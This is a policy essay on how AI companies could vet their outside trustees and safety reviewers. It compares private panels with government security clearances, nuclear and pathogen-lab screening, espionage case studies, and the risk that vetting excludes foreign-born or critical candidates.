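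These are only recommendations, but organisations "almost invariably" follow them. An AI company would find an advisory panel easier to accept than one that could order it to share its secrets, but also easier to ignore. A British department that rejects a judge's advice may have to defend itself in court or to ministers, while a company would not. So the company should have to tell its trustees whenever it departs from the panel's advice, and publish how often it does.

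Job candidates can't use the British panel. The same rule would be a serious flaw in an AI company's version, because most of the people refused would be candidates. Britain makes an exception for people applying to certain bodies that oversee the intelligence agencies, who have separate arrangements, and this is a closer match for an AI company's overseers.

The panel is also less independent than having a judge as chair suggests. The Cabinet Office's security group pays its costs and staffs its secretariat. The government's chief security officer appraises the chair every year, and the government's vetting service reports to the same officer. If a dispute threatens the panel's independence, the chair can bypass that officer and go to the department's top civil servant. Retired judges with secure reputations can probably stay independent under this arrangement. A new panel at an AI company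 would have no reputation yet, so it should receive several years' budget in advance and have no ties to the company's security department.

Anthropic already accepts the principle for its own staff. They can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the official in charge of the policy, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The policy has no such channel for a reviewer who thinks the company rejected them for being critical.

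### A process for AI companies

An AI company could combine these parts roughly as follows:

1. The company and its trustees publish the grounds for refusal, such as lying on the form, a hidden obligation to a foreign state, a listed conflict of interest or a record of breaking confidentiality. They state that criticism of the company is not a ground.
2. Either side can nominate candidates.
3. A firm that the trustees choose gathers the facts for a fixed fee. The company's security staff can pass on what they know but don't see the file.
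4. The candidate sees the facts against them and replies, which the law may require anyway.
5. A panel of three decides within 21 days. It could consist of a trustee, a retired judge and a security specialist who doesn't work for the company. The company can object in writing.
6. A refused candidate gets written reasons and has 14 days to appeal to someone who took no part in the decision, and who has another 14 days to answer.
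7. The firm deletes the file 90 days after a refusal or the end of the role, unless a law or a lawsuit requires it to wait. It keeps only the decision, the date and the ground.

When the candidate is a prospective trustee, a second outsider should replace the sitting trustee on the panel. Otherwise the trustees could use vetting to keep out someone who would disturb them.

Suppose the company objects to an academic who strongly criticized its last Risk Report, citing foreign influence because a university in the Gulf once funded the academic's laboratory. The vetting firm finds that the grant ended three years ago and that the academic declared it. The panel clears the academic and asks them to report any new foreign money. Without this process, the company could have invited someone else.

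A refusal and an appeal could take 49 days, but Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, so a candidate could win an appeal after the review had ended. The company should therefore vet a pool of reviewers in advance. If the panel misses its deadline, the candidate could start with the report's conclusions and wait for the rest. Treating silence as full acceptance, as the nuclear protocol does, would be reckless if the report contained a method for defeating a safeguard.

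The company might warn the panel about a candidate but refuse to identify its source. A special advocate could test the warning, but the panel would still have to guess whether it was true. If the panel always demanded proof, it would eventually admit someone it shouldn't. It may be best to let the candidate review a less sensitive section instead. Panel members may also want to keep a well-paid role, so they should serve a single fixed term.

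This would depend on the company's continued consent. Its board could repeal the rules, and on Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's stock-market filing, the founders and employees there could together overrule the trust. Writing the vetting process into the contract with an evaluator's employer would make the process harder to drop halfway through a review.

Refused candidates may also stay quiet. For its October assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its findings, and candidates should have the same right to say that a company has refused them. Many wouldn't use it, because few people want to announce that they failed a security check. The third party that checks about once a year whether Anthropic follows its own procedures could instead publish the number of refusals, the grounds for each, and how many of the refused candidates had publicly criticised the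 company.

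## Can private vetting replace a government clearance?

Private vetting can replace a government clearance for most of what AI companies show their outside overseers, because most of it isn't classified. It can't replace one for classified material, which people need the government's permission to see. The hard cases are unclassified findings that a foreign intelligence service would badly want, such as a method for defeating a model's safeguards. A private check on the people who see these findings misses anything about them that only governments know, though people with government clearances have also leaked and spied.

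### From sponsorship to continuous vetting

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person is eligible to see classified information. Americans can't apply for one on their own. According to RAND, a government agency must sponsor them, and they must need classified information for their official duties. If they work for a private company, the company usually needs a facility clearance as well, which it can get only if it has classified work to do.

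These rules would restrict an AI company even if it had a facility clearance. Contractors must request as few personal clearances as possible and may not build up a reserve of cleared people. They may sponsor outside consultants, whom the rules treat as employees for security purposes. An AI company with a defence contract could therefore probably sponsor a reviewer who needed to read a classified test result, but not one who needed to read only an unclassified Risk Report.

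Once they have a sponsor, applicants fill in the SF-86, which asks about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and more, in many cases going back seven or ten years. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which handles background investigations for most of the government, then investigates them. It mainly searches records for a Secret clearance, and for Top Secret it also interviews the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. An adjudicator then uses the SEAD-4 guidelines to decide whether the applicant is eligible. Successful applicants sign a lifelong confidentiality agreement and may see only the classified information their work requires.

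Until recently, most people with a clearance went five to ten years between thorough reviews, according to Intelligence Community News' *Closing Insider Threat Gaps*. Continuous vetting now adds automated searches for new arrests, debts and other warning signs between reviews. The law behind these searches requires agencies to combine government, commercial, credit, social media and watchlist data, according to PolicyRisk. People with clearances must also report foreign travel and close foreign contacts.

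The government clearance process is slow, though it has improved. More than 725,000 investigations were pending in June 2018, according to Intelligence Community News. In early 2025, a Top Secret clearance took about eight months on average. The wait may have fallen since then, according to DiMolfetta's June 2026 article, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*. But an agency official described using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human, so "hours" may apply only to some steps or simple cases.

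A clearance that takes eight months would come too late for a reviewer who has 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. At Anthropic's pace of a report every three to six months, one or two more reports would come out before the reviewer was cleared. Agencies can grant interim clearances sooner, but they don't have to.

Britain also requires a sponsor. Its two most relevant levels are Security Check and Developed Vetting. Security Check, for regular access to secret material, covers criminal, credit and MI5 records. Developed Vetting, for regular access to top secret material, adds a long interview, a closer look at the person's finances and interviews with referees. The lower levels are a counter-terrorist check and an accreditation check, which is mainly for airport workers.

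### Government and private vetting compared

| Function | US clearance | Private vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Police records | FBI and local records, including some that are sealed from the public | Public court records and commercial databases |
| Intelligence records | Yes | No |
| Candour | Refusing to answer usually means no clearance | Refusing to answer can mean no access |
| Penalty for lying | Up to five years in prison | Loss of the role, and perhaps a lawsuit |
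| Recognition elsewhere | Other agencies must usually accept it | Only by agreement |
| Appeal | Written reasons, a chance to reply and a review | Whatever the company offers |
| Access to classified material | Yes, if the person needs it for their work | Never |

Access to intelligence records is the most important practical difference between a government clearance and private vetting, but the records' value depends on how many compromised people the agencies already know about. Suppose, using invented figures, that one overseer in 50 is compromised and that US agencies have a warning on file for one in five of the compromised overseers. If the company turned away everyone with a warning, about one in 62 of the remaining overseers would be compromised. The records would help, but four in five of the compromised overseers would still get through.

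The difference in candour between private and government vetting is smaller than it looks. A government can't make applicants answer its questions either, and can only refuse them a clearance. It gets more honest answers mainly because applicants who lie can go to prison, although an overseer with a good reputation might fear exposure almost as much.

For evaluators who work with several AI companies, it matters whether one company accepts another's vetting. METR's staff could face separate private checks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, each with its own form. Even government agencies have trouble accepting each other's clearances. *Security Clearance Reciprocity*, published by INSA, a trade group for intelligence contractors, urged agencies to stop judging people to the same standard twice. It also set a 30-day goal for moving people who already had clearances into a new post. AI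 companies could probably do better, since a few of them could agree on one set of checks and accept each other's results.

Appeals against a refused clearance can be fairly thorough. People who work for defence contractors can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, and the Defense Department has long published these decisions without the applicants' names. An AI company could publish its own vetting decisions in the same way, so that overseers could learn which foreign ties it had accepted. But the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that outside bodies generally can't review the merits of a clearance decision, so an applicant who loses inside the executive branch has few other options.

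Governments can also withdraw clearances for political reasons. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency who had contradicted the president's claims about the 2020 election. The order also suspended clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. If AI companies required clearances for all their overseers, a president could remove any overseer, or shut out a whole evaluation firm, without having to persuade a court that anyone was untrustworthy.

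### Findings that only a clearance can open

Some safety findings are classified no matter who produces them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear weapon design information by default. If an evaluator got a model to produce a working design, the transcript could be classified as soon as it existed, even if no government employee was involved.

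Anthropic has dealt with this by leaving the sensitive part of the work to officials. In August 2025 it described working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, to test whether its models gave dangerous nuclear advice. The agency gave Anthropic's technical staff a list of warning signs that it could share, and they used it to build a filter for worrying conversations. A trustee without a clearance could read about how well the filter worked but could not see all the information the list was based on.

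Cryptography may be the next area of AI work to require a government clearance. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story from early December, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was considering requiring US clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and wanted the first look at significant code-breaking results. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the agency's request, according to Reuters' two anonymous sources. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

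If the NSA adopts the rules and they cover reviewers, nobody without a clearance could check a company's findings about its model's ability to break codes. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research that Americans couldn't. This is a good reason to doubt that secrecy would last, but a few months' head start could still matter if the companies used it to repair vulnerable systems.

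Clearances also make it harder for overseers to speak in public. METR can now publish its view of a Risk Report as long as it leaves out confidential details. An evaluator who had read classified evidence would risk prosecution for revealing it, and people with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing to the government before publishing it. A company could avoid some of this by having a cleared reviewer examine the classified part and uncleared reviewers examine everything else, but the public would then have to trust the cleared reviewer's opinion with very little evidence.

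### A cleared person can still have a conflict

Private vetting can also check for ties to rival developers or investors, which a clearance doesn't screen for. Suppose a former intelligence officer with a Top Secret clearance becomes an Anthropic trustee while giving OpenAI paid advice. The officer would list the advisory work on the SF-86, but an adjudicator would have little reason to object, because OpenAI is an American company and the work doesn't threaten classified information. SEAD-4's guideline on outside activities covers only those that conflict with a person's security duties.

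A clearance can also miss financial conflicts of interest. Sidney Gilman could have held one while giving a hedge fund the results of a drug trial over the phone. The SF-86, the questionnaire for clearance applicants, asks about debts and foreign assets, but shares in an American AI company would look like a sign of financial health.

The US government checks its own staff for financial conflicts of interest separately from the clearance process, and someone can pass either check and fail the other. A criminal law bars federal employees from handling matters in which they have a financial interest, and ethics officials review the financial disclosures that many of them must file.

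AI companies like to appoint people with national security careers. Paul Nakasone, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in June 2024, had led the NSA until that February, and Richard Fontaine's national security background was part of his appeal as an Anthropic trustee. Such a career is decent evidence of discretion, and a company may be tempted to skip further vetting because of it, but the company should still ask for the same declaration of shareholdings and outside work that it would want from an academic.

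### What security specialists propose

Thiergart and colleagues left open whether the private scheme in their SL5 Standard is strong enough. They had in mind a very capable adversary, an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and the help of a state.

They suggest three ways a government might help. A company could take on classified contracts, which would let it sponsor some staff for clearances. The government could share information about particular people. Or Congress could pass a law giving companies new powers to vet.

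Classified contracts would do little for overseers, because only people who need classified information can get a clearance. Government agencies could help more by sharing information with companies, but they would worry about revealing their sources, and a company that learned a reviewer was under suspicion might tip off the reviewer by suddenly cancelling a meeting. A law could settle who gets checked and what the company learns, but it would take the longest.

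The SL5 Task Force's working text from June 2026 describes two routes. The task force says a formal government partnership would give the strongest assurance, though it might need a new law. Companies could run the other route, the SenL scheme, alone, but it would "benefit greatly" from government information. The task force still hasn't answered its own question, but it seems to have become more doubtful about purely private vetting for the most sensitive jobs.

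Gekker and colleagues also want the government involved, arguing that a private company can't defend itself alone against a foreign state. They propose adapting facility and personnel clearances to AI companies' employees and contractors, and sharing classified intelligence about threats. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI companies and discloses that it could profit from several of the recommendations. This conflict of interest matters less for personnel vetting, which isn't among the services Irregular lists. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to protect AI systems, with personnel security as one of its five parts.

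None of these proposals was written with trustees in mind. A reviewer hired under contract might count as a contractor in the scheme Gekker and colleagues describe, but a trustee who takes no instructions from the company probably wouldn't.

### The June memorandum

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure advanced AI. These partnerships may include help with personnel vetting. The 120-day deadline for forming them passed in early October.

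The memorandum uses the word "may" and lists vetting alongside sharing threat intelligence, testing AI systems together and protecting data centres, so an agency could meet the deadline without vetting anyone. It also depends on available funding and doesn't give companies a right to demand help.

The provision also doesn't say whose personnel the agencies may help to vet. An agency could decide that this includes METR's embedded evaluators, or even a trustee, but it could just as easily help vet only people on an AI company's payroll. In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel discuss the provision as a way to keep foreign employees in sensitive jobs, but don't mention overseers.

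No agency appears to have announced a vetting service under the memorandum. On 8 December the NSA said it was working with AI companies to protect them from spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). As reported, the statement did not mention vetting. Agencies may be helping privately, but an overseer cannot find out whether that help includes a search for their name.

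Another part of the memorandum could bring some evaluators into the government's clearance system. It directs the Office of Personnel Management to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. Some members would presumably need clearances, but these would be for their government work and would not entitle them to see an AI company's files.

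### Nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories

American law already has a middle course, in which a private organisation does most of the vetting and the government searches its own records.

Operators of nuclear power plants must vet everyone allowed into the protected parts of a plant without an escort, including contractors. The operator checks the person's identity, past jobs and credit history, asks others about their character and arranges a psychological assessment. It also sends their fingerprints to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which passes them to the FBI, and receives their criminal history in return. The operator then decides whether to grant access. It must repeat the criminal and credit checks at least every five years and train staff to notice worrying behaviour.

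The industry has also solved some problems that AI companies still face. Operators tell each other who has been granted or refused access, so someone refused at one plant can't simply try another. Anyone refused can learn why and ask for an impartial review within the company.

Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and toxins split vetting with the government in a different way. Anyone who will have access, including a visiting scientist or a student, sends fingerprints and a form to the FBI. The FBI checks for legal bars to access, such as a serious criminal conviction or suspected involvement in terrorism. Another federal agency then refuses the person or grants approval for up to three years. The laboratory learns the result but doesn't get the FBI's files. For the most dangerous agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax, the laboratory must also judge the person's suitability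 itself and keep watching for problems.

The laboratory model is better for AI overseers. It applies to people with access, whether or not the laboratory employs them, so trustees and reviewers would need no special category. Most foreign citizens can pass its vetting, while clearances are mainly for US citizens. The company would not receive a file that it could use against a critic. The model is also close to what Khawam and Schnabel suggest for employees.

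In one possible AI version, an overseer about to see a dangerous method would send fingerprints and a short form directly to a federal agency. The agency would search criminal, immigration and intelligence records and answer "no bar found" or "barred" within, say, 15 days. The company or an independent panel would still check references, foreign funding and conflicts of interest. Anyone barred could challenge the record with the agency.

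Congress would probably have to create this check, as it did for nuclear plants and pathogens. The FBI needs legal authority to search criminal histories for a private organisation's access decisions, and a presidential memorandum is unlikely to be enough. The law would also have to define which AI findings trigger the check. This is harder than listing pathogens by name, because legislators can't name a new way to defeat a safeguard before someone discovers it.

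These systems have also cleared people who later came under suspicion. Sharif Mobley, an American who worked as a labourer at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, passed the required checks. In 2010 Yemen arrested him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Nobody has shown that he harmed a plant, and he may have become dangerous only after he left. "No bar found" means that the government's records don't contain a listed problem, and a company would be unwise to infer more from it.

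### Do clearances work?

The best-known studies of this question cover people who were caught. Katherine Herbig, a researcher for the Defense Department, studied 209 Americans involved in espionage or similar crimes between 1947 and 2015. Many had clearances, and many had volunteered their services to a foreign government after years in a trusted job, long after any hiring check.

Ana Montes is the more troubling kind of case, because Cuba had recruited her before she joined the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1985. She became the agency's leading analyst on Cuba and passed a polygraph test in 1994. A colleague reported a suspicion about her in 1996, but she was not arrested until 2001. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow from 1985 to 1994, passed two polygraph tests in that time and paid $540,000 in cash for a house.

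These cases show that clearances fail, but not how often they succeed. Here is a rough calculation, which assumes that about 4 million Americans had clearances in a typical year:

Known cases per year: 209 ÷ 69 ≈ 3

Known cases per cleared person per year: 3 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

Even if the authorities caught only one spy in 20, the true rate of spying would be about one person in 66,000 a year, and lower still without the people in Herbig's study who had no clearance. Clearances may have little to do with how low this rate is, since hardly anyone would spy even without them. To measure their effect, researchers would have to give secrets to people who had failed the vetting and count how many leaked them, which no government will allow. Overseers of AI companies may also face a higher risk than the average cleared person, because many cleared people know nothing that a foreign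 intelligence service wants.

The case of Jack Teixeira shows what can go wrong after a clearance is granted. Teixeira, a computer specialist in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, got a Top Secret clearance in 2021 and was soon sharing classified documents with friends on Discord, a chat platform. His school had suspended him in 2018 over remarks about guns and Molotov cocktails, and the local police then refused him a firearms licence. When he applied again in 2020, he cited his position of trust in the government and got the licence. The police seem to have relied on the military's judgement of him, though the military had even more reason at the time to ask what the police thought of him.

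Members of Teixeira's unit repeatedly noticed him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job. Air Force investigators found that some of them failed to report it properly, and that proper reporting could have made the leak shorter and smaller. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Continuous vetting couldn't have covered his private chats, but a rule limiting him to the files he needed would have prevented most of the harm.

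Biologists have had a similar debate. In 2008 the Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had died by suicide that July, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had a clearance, but an expert panel later found that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him if the people responsible had known about it, and that they could have found it in his medical records. The government had the power to check those records, which private screeners lack, but didn't use it.

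After the Ivins case, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity whether all laboratories with dangerous pathogens should have a formal personnel reliability programme. These programmes, which the military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons, add medical and psychological screening and constant supervision. In its 2009 report, the board advised against a national programme. It found little evidence that such measures could predict who would become a threat and worried that they would drive good scientists out of the field. It preferred to strengthen the existing checks and encourage colleagues to report problems.

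Many of the board's members were scientists, who had reason to dislike more screening. The government partly overruled the board in 2012 by requiring suitability assessments for the most dangerous pathogens, but nobody seems to have produced the missing evidence since. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* takes a similar view of AI companies. It treats thorough vetting as evidence that a company has its insider risk under control, but warns that even world-class personnel security can't remove the risk, particularly from foreign agents.

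### Which findings need a government check?

The right check depends on what the overseer will see and who might want it:

| Finding | Against carelessness, rivals and traders | Against a foreign intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions of a Risk Report | Private check and a declaration of interests | Nothing more |
| Evidence about how a model was trained | The same, with close attention to ties to rivals | Reading only on the company's premises or equipment |
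| Method for defeating a safeguard or making a weapon | The same, with interviews | Government record check if possible; otherwise, no access unless the review depends on it |
| Classified information | Clearance and a declaration of interests | Clearance, with access to as little as possible |

Ties to rivals and investors are the easiest for a company to vet without government help. Most of these ties are lawful and many are public, so an overseer has less reason to hide them, and the government has no special knowledge of them. A clearance would take a long time and reveal very little more.

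Criminals and terrorists who want a method for making a pathogen are harder to screen out privately. Private checks will find some people with violent records, but the FBI's files are much better, and the government can also search a terrorist watchlist that isn't public. A yes-or-no answer from the government would be most useful here, and it would be fairly cheap because few overseers need to see a complete method.

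A company can't count on private vetting or a government clearance to stop a capable foreign intelligence service. Cuba got Montes past the US government, and a state that spent years preparing an agent could probably get one past an AI company. The company should assume that a reviewer might be compromised and arrange the work so that one person can't take much away. It could show the method on a machine that can't copy files, have two evaluators from different organisations present, and keep the most harmful steps out of the written report.

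Refusing access to evaluators whose job is to find such methods would mean cancelling the test. If no government check is available, the company has to weigh a small chance of a leak against the chance that a dangerous flaw stays in the model because nobody from outside looked for it. The risk of leaving the flaw in place will often be larger if criminals could find it on their own by experimenting with the public model.

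## Whom would vetting exclude?

Strict vetting would exclude more technical evaluators than trustees. Many people who know how to test frontier models grew up abroad or used to work for one of the developers. Trustees can come from a much wider range of fields, including law, economics and public health, so a company can usually find another candidate if it turns one away. Graded rules, which limit what some people see instead of refusing them, would keep most of the evaluators, but those with limited access could check less.

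### Tracing the talent figures

In Just Security, Khawam and Schnabel warn that treating every foreigner as a risk would push talent out of American AI. They write that roughly 70 per cent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated. They also write that 38 per cent of researchers at leading AI conferences took their first degrees in China, and that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work in the United States.

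The 70 per cent comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It merged three top-100 lists of US researchers, ranked by papers, by citations and by a measure combining the two, into one list of 217 people. Fifty came from China and 14 from India. Just Security dates the figure to July 2023, but the papers it is based on appeared between 2010 and 2021. Most of the 217 were late in their careers or retired by September 2022. The count also doesn't separate foreign citizens from immigrants who have become US citizens.

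The other two figures are much weaker. They appear in "Version 3.0" of *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, a web page with no named authors. MacroPolo, the think tank that created the tracker, had already reported a higher share. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) put the share of top researchers with Chinese first degrees at 29 per cent in 2019 and 47 per cent in 2022. The home page of the site that hosts Version 3.0, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, also gives 47 per cent. The same site carries a notice from MacroPolo that it had closed and would publish nothing new there.

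Version 3.0 says that the share of researchers worldwide with Chinese first degrees rose from 27 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024. Older figures in VnExpress' *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* show the same rise, but for top researchers at American institutions between 2019 and 2022. The 38 per cent in Version 3.0 is therefore probably the real figure for American institutions, mislabelled as worldwide.

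The 72 per cent figure is probably wrong. The Economist applied MacroPolo's method to almost 4,000 authors from the December 2025 NeurIPS conference, the largest AI research meeting, and found that 68 per cent of those with Chinese first degrees had stayed in China. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is consistent with this. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the study found that the share of top researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4 per cent in 2022 to 34.2 per cent in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent.

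Khawam and Schnabel's argument still holds after these corrections. The Economist found that about 35 per cent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, the same share as had one from America. Company staff may differ from this group, since the most secretive laboratories publish little. Of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, 15 per cent had a degree from a Chinese institution.

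None of these studies counted overseers, and where someone earned a degree does not establish their citizenship. The figures are some guide to technical evaluators, who come from the same universities and companies as the researchers, but they are almost no guide to trustees. Nobody seems to publish the nationalities of AI evaluators. A fair guess is that a ban on people educated in China would remove between 15 and 35 per cent of the technical candidates in the United States.

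### The June 2026 export order

A government can also exclude foreign reviewers without vetting anyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 targeted foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order led Anthropic to suspend Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way to get round Fable's safeguards, and it considered that workaround minor.

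The rule depended on immigration status, not birthplace. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that export rules don't treat citizens or lawful residents as foreign persons. Rumours spread that the Anthropic researcher Andrej Karpathy had lost access, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reports that he has a green card and was exempt. A colleague on a temporary work visa would not have been exempt, however trustworthy they were.

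Two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. The passage quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) does not mention anyone else. The change apparently let foreign evaluators from approved organisations resume work but still excluded foreign academics reviewing the model independently. Fortune (2026) reported that the department relaxed the remaining controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. An independent foreign reviewer who needed the model would have lost 18 days, more than half of the 30 days Anthropic gives reviewers to comment.

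The order may not have been lawful. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that someone who types a question into a model never sees its weights or source code, so it is hard to argue that the company has released the technology to them. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. But a court would probably not rule before a 30-day review ended, so an evaluation team can protect itself better by making sure at least two people can do each job.

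### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative is the clearest warning about screening that falls mostly on one group. It ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and was meant to fight economic espionage. The department never published a full list of cases, so MIT Technology Review tried to count them in December 2021. It found 77 cases with more than 150 defendants, of whom about a quarter had been convicted and nearly 90 per cent were of Chinese heritage.

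The conviction figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the people still facing charges were abroad or missing. The cases against academics are a fairer test, and many of them failed. These cases often accused a researcher of leaving ties off a form, not of theft. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with hiding Chinese connections from the Energy Department. They dropped the case a year later, after department officials said Chen had not been required to report those connections. Anming Hu lost an engineering post at the University of Tennessee and spent more than a year under house arrest before a judge acquitted Hu in September 2021.

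Researchers who were never charged felt the effects too. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) cites a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt racially profiled by the US government, compared with about 9 per cent of other researchers. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again.

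Worried scientists were probably more likely to answer the survey, and people who think about leaving often stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions. The reluctance to apply for grants is more relevant to AI companies, because a qualified reviewer who expects humiliating questions can decline the invitation, and a company that counts only the candidates it rejects won't know that its vetting put them off.

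The initiative's defenders have serious arguments. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. A month later another jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with no Chinese ancestry, of lying about a Chinese talent programme. Defenders also argue that Chinese agencies often approach people with family or professional ties to China, so a high share of Chinese-heritage defendants does not by itself prove that prosecutors were prejudiced. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the initiative, concluded that genuine security concerns had driven it. But he said that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression that people with ties to China faced a lower standard of proof. In September 2024 the House of Representatives voted to revive the initiative, but the bill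 did not become law.

This defence works well for spying and theft but poorly for incomplete forms, which are mostly what an AI company will find when it vets its reviewers. When an affiliation is missing, the company should ask the reviewer about it. The company also has less excuse than a prosecutor for acting on weak evidence, because it can instead offer the reviewer a different section of the report.

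### Allies, former rivals, activists and people with debts

Citizens of friendly countries can also look suspicious. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to the Justice Department about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. According to Capeloto (2024), in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy*, Cruz noted that the centre's leaders were foreign citizens and alleged that it had tried to shape American policy without registering as a foreign agent. His examples included co-hosting a San Francisco conference on testing AI models, answering government requests for comment and testifying at a Senate forum. These activities are ordinary work for a policy institute, and the letter was an allegation, not a finding. But a cautious company might see "foreign agent" in a news search and drop anyone who had worked at the centre.

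A company that refused everyone on a foreign government's payroll would lose some of its best testers. Anthropic said in June that it had worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations to test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. The British government pays the institute's staff to do this work.

Former employees and directors of rivals are valuable for a similar reason. Helen Toner, who now leads CSET, served on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023 and saw how a frontier company informs its directors. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she argued that AI companies should share more of their safety information with the government, auditors and the public. A permanent ban on former directors of rivals would exclude her, but a one-year wait would not.

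Vetting could exclude activists even if no one misuses it against critics. In 2024 and 2025 police arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. Such an arrest can appear in a records search alongside burglaries and frauds. Blocking a door in public is poor evidence that someone would publish a company's secrets, though a company could reasonably worry about a person who had promised to do so.

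Rejecting people for old convictions would exclude some groups far more than others. Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 8 per cent of American adults, but a third of Black men, had a felony conviction. Criminal records also lose their predictive value over time. Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura found in 2009 that people arrested for robbery at 18 were no more likely to be arrested than others their age after about eight years without another arrest. Their study measured arrests rather than leaks, but there is even less evidence for rejecting a statistician over a 20-year-old burglary.

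SEAD-4 lets adjudicators excuse debts that came from illness, divorce or losing a job if the person has handled them responsibly. AI companies should do the same, because steadily paying off a hospital bill is some evidence of a reviewer's reliability. A hidden gambling debt is more worrying because someone could use it to blackmail the reviewer.

Some people will refuse to answer. In 2007, 28 contract workers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, many of them long-serving scientists, sued over a new background check that asked about treatment for drug use and put open-ended questions to their referees. The Supreme Court ruled for the government in 2011 without a dissent, but the questions had antagonised people the laboratory already trusted. Others may refuse because they have escaped a violent partner, or because an honest answer about their private life could endanger them in another country.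 A company can lose fewer of these people by asking narrower questions. To apply its conflict rules, Anthropic needs to know whether a reviewer has a partner at the company, but not who else the reviewer has lived with.

### Do former officials and the wealthy pass more easily?

Former officials and wealthy candidates probably have an advantage on most checks. A former official has filled in longer forms before, knows referees the screener will respect, and may have held a clearance for decades. A wealthy candidate can pay off a debt before the credit search, hire a lawyer to answer the questions, and live without outside work. Larry Summers had both advantages when he joined OpenAI's board. Rich people do own more shares that could create a conflict, and diplomats have more foreign contacts to explain. But the rich can sell their shares, and screeners expect a diplomat to know foreigners.

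A board or panel of such people may keep secrets well and still miss problems. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five overseers has a 40 per cent chance of noticing a flaw in a safety argument. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. If their careers have been so similar that they all notice the same things, it stays at 40 per cent. Real groups fall between the two, and vetting that favours one kind of career pushes them towards the lower figure.

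Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2006 study of mock juries, Samuel Sommers found that racially mixed juries discussed more of the facts than all-white ones and made fewer errors. The defendant was Black, so the effect may be smaller when race has nothing to do with the question. Former officials may still make good overseers, since someone who has run an intelligence agency may notice a security problem that a biologist would miss. But a company should worry if vetting leaves only former officials. It could keep more of the other candidates by paying reviewers properly and covering independent legal advice on the forms.

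### How many candidates would remain?

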